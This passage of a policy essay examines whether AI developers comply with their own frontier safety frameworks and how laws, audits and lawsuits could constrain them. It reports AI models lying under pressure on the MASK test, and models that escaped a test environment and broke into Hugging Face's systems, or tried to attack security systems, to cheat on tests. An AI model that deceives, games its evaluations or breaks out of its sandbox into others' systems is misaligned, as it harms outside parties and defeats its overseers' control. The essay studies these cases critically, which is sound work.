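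The stricter cyber threshold is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as Critical because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". OpenAI could have avoided that conclusion more easily under the 2023 wording, which referred to all software. But it lowered the threshold for Critical 17 months earlier, when it had no model at that level and may not have expected one so soon.

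## Do developers do what their frameworks say?

Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework to see what a developer changed, but checking whether the developer follows the unchanged clauses is much harder because most of the testing and decision-making happens inside the company. The broadest study of compliance looked at the pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023, when few of them had a framework.

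### The White House and Seoul pledges

Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators from the wording of the eight White House commitments. For example, they divided the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. A company earned a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

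The 16 companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple did worst with four (13%), though Apple had signed at least ten months later than the others. The commitment with the lowest average, 17%, was protecting model weights. Eleven companies earned no points for it, and the three highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) earned two out of three. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9% in one place, which can't be right because these scores limit the average to 21% at most.

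These figures measure what companies disclosed, and a company could have kept a promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, covering seven indicators, was a promise to publish something. For the other 23 indicators, a zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Secrecy probably explains much of the result on weights, since developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half got full marks because they made no models of that kind.

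Companies did much better on some indicators than on others. All 16 had reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. No company could show that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology. Companies may start with the promises that help them sell, but three indicators out of 30 can't establish this.

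The promise developers made in Seoul is easier to check, because it required a public document by February 2025. Ten months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed only twelve of the twenty signatories, so at most twelve can have met the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, so at most eleven met it with a finished document. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) applied to future models "not currently in development", so it excluded everything the company was then selling. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months and took just over six.

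A late document is easy to identify, but most disputes about compliance are more complicated. A company may break a clause, interpret it in a way that excuses the company's conduct, or publish too little for anyone to tell whether it complied. Many of the complaints come from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and argues that companies shouldn't write the standards used to judge them. The group looks for failures, so its list of cases can't show how often companies comply, but outsiders can check many of its claims against what the companies have written.

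### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's finished framework, dated 20 August 2025, contains one of the few numerical limits that any developer has set for itself. As a condition of deployment, xAI (2025) required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model fails a question if it gives a consistent answer when asked neutrally and then contradicts it. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass.

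Six days later xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports that a new coding model had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, almost 22 percentage points above the limit. xAI said it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk to be low because the model was less capable than Grok 4, its main model, at tasks such as hacking.

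The framework has no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, pointed this out and questioned why anyone worried about losing control of AI would exclude coding agents. The Midas Project argues that the danger may be greater for models that carry out tasks by themselves. xAI's model card also weakens its excuse. In it, the company said it ran most of the same safety tests as on Grok 4 because people could use the model for general chat.

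xAI could have made better arguments. Its framework allows elsewhere that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies, but xAI did not claim this for the coding model. It could also have argued that MASK was the wrong test. xAI suspected that its safety training had itself raised the dishonesty rate, by teaching the model to answer every question that showed no clear intent to do harm. If a test penalises a model for safety training, a company has a good reason to replace the test. But xAI had chosen MASK and published the limit less than a week before.

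This is the best-documented breach of a framework, because xAI published both the 50% limit and the 71.9% result. The documents do not show whether the breach put anyone at greater risk, or whether xAI ignored its limit to launch on time.

xAI was less open about its other numerical limit. The framework also makes it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. As the LessWrong post noted, xAI did not report whether the coding model had met this condition. It reported that the model answered almost no harmful requests on a broader test, which is reassuring but does not answer the question.

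Later xAI models scored close to the limit on dishonesty. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for business customers, lists that model's rate as 47% when it reasons step by step before answering and 63% when it does not. xAI's framework doesn't specify which setting counts. According to the Midas Project, the later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. The group calls this an "honesty rate" but compares it with the limit on dishonesty.

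A score just below a limit can be luck, or it can mean that the company adjusted the model until it passed, whether in an honest effort to comply or to game the test. If a test had 1,000 questions, the typical random error in a score near 50% would be about 1.6 points. A score of 49% would therefore not reliably distinguish a model below the limit from one slightly above it, though an error of that size could not explain a score of 71.9%.

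### OpenAI's reading of its own clause

OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in February 2026 concerned a table in its Preparedness Framework. The table describes risks in one column and lists the safeguards they require in the next. For a model with "High" ability in cybersecurity, OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that the model acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. These safeguards therefore protect against dangers that can arise before any customer uses the model.

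On 5 February, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had been monitoring the model's use inside the company, but only by reviewing actions after they had happened. It acknowledged in the report that this would not be adequate for the kind of report its framework requires on internal deployment, so if that requirement applied, OpenAI had not met it.

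OpenAI argued that the clause did not apply. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model has High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

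The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the framework, so OpenAI did not invent the condition after the fact. But the phrase appears in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. Elsewhere, the entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report if a model has High ability in any tracked area. This could mean any High model, or only one that also has long-range autonomy. The text is therefore less clear than some critics suggest, although their reading is the more natural one.

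*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, is especially useful because it predates the dispute, so its author had no stake in the outcome. It took the clause to mean that High ability in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. This matches the critics' interpretation, though "probably" hints at the ambiguity that OpenAI later described. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to the Midas Project.

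Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, it had little evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. Yet elsewhere in the same safety report, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at a US government centre had also seen the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours.

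OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It was also uncertain whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, but there it treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required under either interpretation of the clause.

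This makes the case a convenient interpretation more than a proven breach. The interpretation was convenient in effect because OpenAI could release the model without first building the extra protection. Drafts and emails from early 2025 might show what the company originally meant, but outsiders don't have them. OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by clarifying the clause before it had a model that the clause might delay. Instead, it published the clarification with the model, when California law already required it to follow its framework.

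### Assessments that nobody outside has seen

Google faced a complaint the same month. According to the Midas Project, Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new risk evaluation with the update.

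A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because the clause depends on how much performance has improved, and a large improvement can matter even if it comes from a new way of running an old model. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

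A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would make Google's first answer wrong. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it, because spending more computing power on each answer can sometimes raise scores a lot without a new model. Whichever model it was, Google would have complied if the additional evaluations were thorough and took place before the launch. Outsiders can establish that Google didn't publish these evaluations with the update, but not what they covered. The evidence that Google didn't publish them comes mainly from a critic's account of the exchange.

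The Midas Project made a broader complaint about OpenAI in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had since published safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the three gave a tier in any category.

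The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the safety reports, but it is harder to know whether OpenAI's staff assigned them privately. The Midas Project maintains that OpenAI promised to publish the assessments, in which case their absence is a breach. If OpenAI promised only to make them, it may have complied without telling anyone. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle this, but the company could by publishing the tiers.

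OpenAI had published some evidence about loss of control in another form. On 1 September it described a test that gave a model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never tried. These results are useful, arguably more so than a tier. But a company that replaces a promised assessment with results of its own choosing can leave out the unfavourable ones without readers knowing.

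### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic followed an expensive clause of its policy in May 2025, when it applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The policy placed the burden of proof on the company, so Anthropic did not wait for evidence that the model was dangerous.

Outsiders can confirm part of this, since anyone with an account can test whether the filters block a question about dangerous pathogens. But they have to rely on what the company says about the security of the weights.

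The framework probably made a difference here, as Karnofsky believes, because Anthropic had no proof of danger that would have forced it to act anyway. But Anthropic could follow the framework and still sell the model. A clause that requires a developer to stop work is a harder test of whether it will do what its framework says, and OpenAI faced such a clause in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's pause and the Hugging Face breach

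In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them.

Critics thought the models had shown "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, asked OpenAI whether they had reached that level. The company did not answer but said it was conducting a thorough review. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the breach. He conceded that OpenAI could dispute this, because one part of the definition refers to flaws "of all severity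 levels" and the models might not have exploited the most serious kind.

OpenAI then reached the Critical threshold with Astra, a model that had no part in the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Between the breach and 1 September, it paused several kinds of work for different lengths of time.

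| What OpenAI paused | How long | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed "fairly quickly", others only after changes | The Hugging Face breach |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The breach, perhaps with the framework |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | The framework |
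| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Unclear |

OpenAI has described the cause in different ways. On 7 August it cited the framework to explain the restrictions on Astra. On 18 August it cited the breach, Astra's test results and rapid progress in its research. That same day it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the breach and was meant to make the training systems more secure.

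The framework best explains the restrictions on Astra, because OpenAI announced them the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required the slowdown. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so a government order is an unlikely cause. The breach better explains the halt to research runs, which OpenAI ordered immediately after the breach.

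The cause of the two-week training pause is harder to identify. OpenAI's posts give no start date, and if the pause began before 7 August, Astra's rating can't have caused it. The two causes may also have worked together. After its models had broken into another company, OpenAI would have been under pressure to slow down even without a framework, and its staff may have been more willing to rate the next model Critical. The framework probably determined which model OpenAI restricted and how publicly it did so, but there is less reason to think it would have led to the same response without the break-in.

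OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but the only figure it gave was for the extra computing cost of monitoring. Commercial losses are harder to estimate. Astra went on sale in early September, about a month after the first announcement, but OpenAI had not announced an earlier date, so outsiders can't tell how late it was. Its rivals did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to because, it said, its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI therefore accepted at least some delay that its competitors avoided, which counts in its favour. According to Fortune, this was also the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

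It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything the clause required. OpenAI paused training and testing of Astra only where they didn't meet the new controls. This is consistent with the clause if those controls were the required standard, because the clause ends the halt once OpenAI has specified one. A company that can write a standard quickly may therefore hardly have to halt work.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August it was still describing the update as future work, and two weeks later it rated Astra under the old version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework by then, but the delay mattered because it had to decide what protection was sufficient for a Critical model while it had one waiting for release. A commitment made in advance should prevent that situation.

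The new safeguards seem stronger. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its protections against cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at launch. But the company ran these tests itself, chose the standard and decided the result was good enough, all within 25 days of announcing that the model might be Critical.

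The breach also bears on the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about protection against a model's own actions inside the company. Five months later, OpenAI lacked enough of that protection to stop two models from attacking an outside firm. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the test had run without them, as is normal when a developer wants to measure everything a model can do. The company also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which models used tools.

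The breach makes OpenAI's earlier excuse much harder to use again, because the models reportedly worked without human direction for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. If they also had High ability in cybersecurity and OpenAI was using them widely inside the company, the framework required the extra safeguards even under OpenAI's own interpretation. The breach doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, because it involved different models and a test may not count as large-scale deployment.

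The rating of the unreleased model that took part in the breach is still unknown. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that "previous models, including GPT‑5.6‑Sol" had been rated High, but did not make clear whether these included the unreleased model. If that model was Critical, OpenAI's duty to halt its development would have begun before the company announced anything about Astra.

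## What can stop a company from weakening its own framework?

In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, each company interpreted a clause it had written itself and decided how much evidence to publish. Lawmakers, auditors and courts have begun to limit that freedom, but a company can weaken its duties in several ways, and most remedies address only some of them. The pharmacy chain, for instance, could leave medicines out of its framework, interpret "major update" to exclude next week's update, raise its limit from two dangerous answers to fifty, or keep the strict clause and ignore it.

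| Remedy | Choosing | Interpreting | Rewriting | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Sets topics but not content | Rarely | Exposes it | Yes, if it comes to light |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly | Partly | Exposes it to a regulator | Yes, with large fines |
| Legal protection for users of NIST or ISO | No | No | No | Weakly |
| Audit against the company's own text | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
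| Audit against an independent standard | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| White House pledge of 2026 | No | No | No | Only if auditors report it |
| State lawsuit | Perhaps, as a public nuisance | If the company misled people | If the company misled people | Yes |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

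The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, and the dangers of models that only its own staff use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer that wrote "we rarely use outside assessors," for example, would have described its approach to outside assessment. California therefore makes it harder for a company to leave a subject out, but the company can still promise very little about it.

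When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the full text for five years.

Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification. Read literally, the rule lets a company raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Friday and explain the new threshold three weeks later. The rule is more useful against silent revisions. Zhu found nine files in which the text had changed but the label had not. Anthropic's log for version 2.0 of its policy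 did not mention that the new version greatly broadened the exception for competitors. A company that made such a change to its SB 53 framework today would have to give a reason.

A company's interpretation of its framework is harder to police. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could offer that defence for its statements about the GPT-5.3-Codex clause. However, the exemption covers only statements, so if a court decided that the clause did require the extra safeguards, OpenAI would have failed to comply by omitting them, even if it had acted in good faith.

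Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The smallest companies that the main duties cover have revenue of about $500 million, so they take in $1 million in under 18 hours. If the state detected one breach in four, the expected fine would be at most $250,000 per breach. A delayed launch is likely to cost far more than that, though bad publicity from a breach might hurt the company more than the fine.

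Detection depends heavily on employees because outsiders don't see the tests. The law forbids retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. According to the committee's list of amendments, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

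### The breach that the law did not cover

The limit on reportable incidents mattered within a year. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). All but one of the law's categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The remaining one concerns models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, and has further conditions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

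OpenAI also wanted a stricter law, although it had opposed SB 53. On 21 August, it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which developers would have to monitor for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development.

The request makes sense commercially as well as for safety, because OpenAI was already paying for new monitoring and a legal duty would make its rivals pay too. In the earlier game between developers A and B, this duty is the outside penalty that makes it worthwhile for both to stay strict. However, the proposed definition of an incident was narrow, covering only conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face incident would qualify, but a model that took over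 OpenAI's own servers and went no further would not.

OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time for an amendment. Legislators did pass two AI auditing bills that OpenAI supported, SB 813 and AB 1405, and Newsom signed them on 9 September. The bills regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require developers to monitor models in training.

### New York and the European Union

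Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and relies on fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will assess the developers and read their frameworks before anything goes wrong.

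The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone much further by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That duty did not depend on a company's framework, so a company could not have avoided it by writing a modest one. Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU Code of Practice gives companies less discretion. It is voluntary, but the underlying duties come from the EU AI Act, so a developer that doesn't sign must show another way of meeting them. Signatories to its safety chapter must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and proceed with a model only if it meets them. They must generally bring in independent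 evaluators, and they must send their framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. When they revise the framework, they must record what changed and why.

The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, which is the most important choice, but a regulator sees the unredacted text and can question it. The fines are also much larger, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

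The Code's list of risks may already have led OpenAI to reverse one piece of tailoring. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the governance framework it published in May 2026 assigns risk tiers in four categories, including harmful manipulation. The four match the Code's list, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Other developers may converge on the same list, since METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter. Still, if OpenAI has not assigned the tiers in practice, the harmful manipulation category has no practical effect.

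### Legal protection for following a framework

Some states have passed laws that give a legal defence to companies that follow a general framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids certain uses of AI, such as building systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI act, as signed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but only if they had also found and cured the violation. Colorado's legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

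If every problem a company finds can be used against it in court, its lawyers may not want anyone to look for problems. A legal defence for companies that find their own violations makes it safer for them to investigate.

But a court needs a way to decide whether a company "substantially complies", and the NIST framework has no pass mark. The easiest evidence to produce is paperwork, such as a risk register, committee minutes and a completed profile. Either of the retailer's two files on its hiring tool would look respectable, including the one that accepted the risk. A company might therefore spend its budget on the documents a judge will see and leave the tool unchanged. Edelman found something similar in employment law, where courts came to accept employers' own ideas of compliance.

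Colorado's condition was better in this respect because a company that has to cure the violation can't rely on its paperwork alone. A state could go further and protect only companies that show what their tests found and what they changed as a result.

### Two documents for one company

A duty to follow one's own framework can encourage a company to promise less. Suppose a state fined the pharmacy chain $10,000 for every breach of its published framework. The chain updates its chatbot 50 times a year and has promised to run the 500 questions before every update. Staff miss the test twice by mistake, so the chain pays $20,000, while a competitor that never promised a test pays nothing. On its lawyers' advice, the chain then replaces "before every update" with "where appropriate". This ends the fines, but the chain might also skip some of the tests.

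SB 53 creates the same incentive, though its small fines limit the effect. A developer can also keep its ambitious promises in one document and its legal duties in another. Anthropic did this shortly before the law took effect, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and would describe what it believed best practice should be, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

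A sceptic would say that the split lets Anthropic choose which promises the state can enforce. The timing supports this view somewhat. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. Within two months, it had dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy. Anthropic explained the change openly and at length, so it did not abandon the commitment quietly, but if the law was supposed to make commitments last, it did not preserve this one.

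Anthropic's reason for the split is also sensible. If a company could be fined for every sentence of its policy, it would be foolish to include a goal it might miss, and the public would learn less about what it was trying to achieve. As Anthropic first described it, the enforceable compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, all of which the company removed from the voluntary policy in February 2026. However, covering a risk does not commit the company to stop work because of it.

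Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may also not be fully separate from its SB 53 framework. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which seems to describe the policy too, so a court might decide that Anthropic has to comply with both. Even if it didn't, the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore could not safely claim to follow the policy while ignoring it, though it could change the policy first.

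OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and the dispute over its missing risk tiers shows how confusing this can be. The tiers appear in its governance framework, while its safety reports follow the Preparedness Framework. A developer that publishes two documents about the same risk should state which one governs if they conflict.

### What an auditor would need to see

Most of the disputes over compliance remain unresolved because the evidence is inside the company. An auditor with enough access could settle several of them. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would need the drafts and emails from early 2025 that show what OpenAI meant by its clause. For Deep Think, they would need Google's additional safety evaluations and the dates staff ran them. To check a pause, they would need the computing logs, which show when a training run stopped.

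*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and co-authors, argues that outsiders should verify developers' safety claims with deep and secure access to non-public information. It also proposes graded levels of assurance, from a limited audit over a fixed period to continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception by the company. Without these grades, "independently audited" could describe either a week of reading documents or a year of inspecting the systems.

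Auditors should have access to the results that staff discarded. If staff repeated only the tests with alarming results, as in the earlier example, the final report would show several careful runs and a reasonable conclusion. An auditor would need the full log to notice that staff never repeated a reassuring result.

Companies worry that giving auditors access could leak trade secrets or model weights. This is a serious concern, but it is more a reason to design audits carefully than to forgo them. Auditors can inspect sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their notes.

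An auditor hired by the developer risks losing a client if it writes an unfavorable report, and there are very few frontier developers to replace that client. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. In an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors reported pollution more truthfully under a similar arrangement, and that the factories then polluted less.

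Several states have passed laws on AI auditing. Illinois passed one in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In California, SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until 2029 to set up the registry, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits it covers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia have comparable laws.

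Auditors can hold a company only to the text they audit against. Both Californian laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 53, complying with state law largely means following one's own framework. An independent, registered auditor could therefore confirm that xAI had kept its promise that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, because no conduct could break that promise. Certification in the chemical industry had the same problem, because members chose their own goals. Such an audit would detect that a company had ignored a firm clause, and might detect that it had stretched a clause's meaning, but it would also give companies another reason to avoid firm clauses.

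### Standards that the company does not write

Accounting separates these jobs. An American company prepares its own accounts, but an independent body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for them, so a chief executive who dislikes the definition of revenue can't change it. Outside auditors check the accounts against those rules, and a government agency can punish a company that breaks them.

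A similar body for AI could define what counts as "meaningful" help with a weapon, how many times staff must run a test, and which results require stronger safeguards. Such a body is the only remedy here that would directly stop a company from choosing easy duties or rewriting hard ones. It would also leave less room for interpretation, because companies could ask it what a rule meant before a launch instead of deciding for themselves afterwards.

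The usual objection is that the science is too young. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing bills partly because national and international standards were still developing. Anthropic warned against locking in "specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time". xAI, for example, suspected that safety training had raised its model's dishonesty rate. If a standards body had required all developers to pass the test used to measure that rate, they might have had to weaken their safety training.

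A standards body could set almost all of its rules without waiting for better AI science. It could require a company to keep all its test results, name the person who can stop a release, publish a changed clause before relying on it, and have an internal audit. Numerical limits are the exception, and it could add them when researchers agree on how to measure the risks.

An independent body would still need protection from the companies it regulates, which employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Even in accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board relaxed its rules on how banks value assets in troubled markets in 2009, after banks and members of Congress pressured it. An independent body makes self-serving changes slower and more visible, but companies can still lobby for them.

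### The White House pledge of September 2026

The federal government has so far preferred to let developers regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name used in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The commitment's four points cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny.

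These are sensible things to promise, given how many frameworks lack them. But Duball quotes a description of the pledge as "morally binding", and the government has announced no penalty for a company that breaks it. The promise of an audit also means little until someone decides what the auditor will measure. If auditors measure each company against its own framework, the pledge will have the same weakness as an audit under SB 53.

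In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. WilmerHale contrasted the commitment with California, where Newsom was deciding which of the session's AI bills to sign while the companies' executives endorsed self-regulation in Washington. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitment legal force, which would change the assessment a great deal, depending on who wrote the details.

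A weak federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In its proposal for Congress, Anthropic argues that federal law should override state law only if it is at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can sometimes enforce a company's promises without any AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

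The complaint's cover cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single breach. But the older statutes have practical advantages, because SB 53 provides only for a fine, while in this case the state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works.

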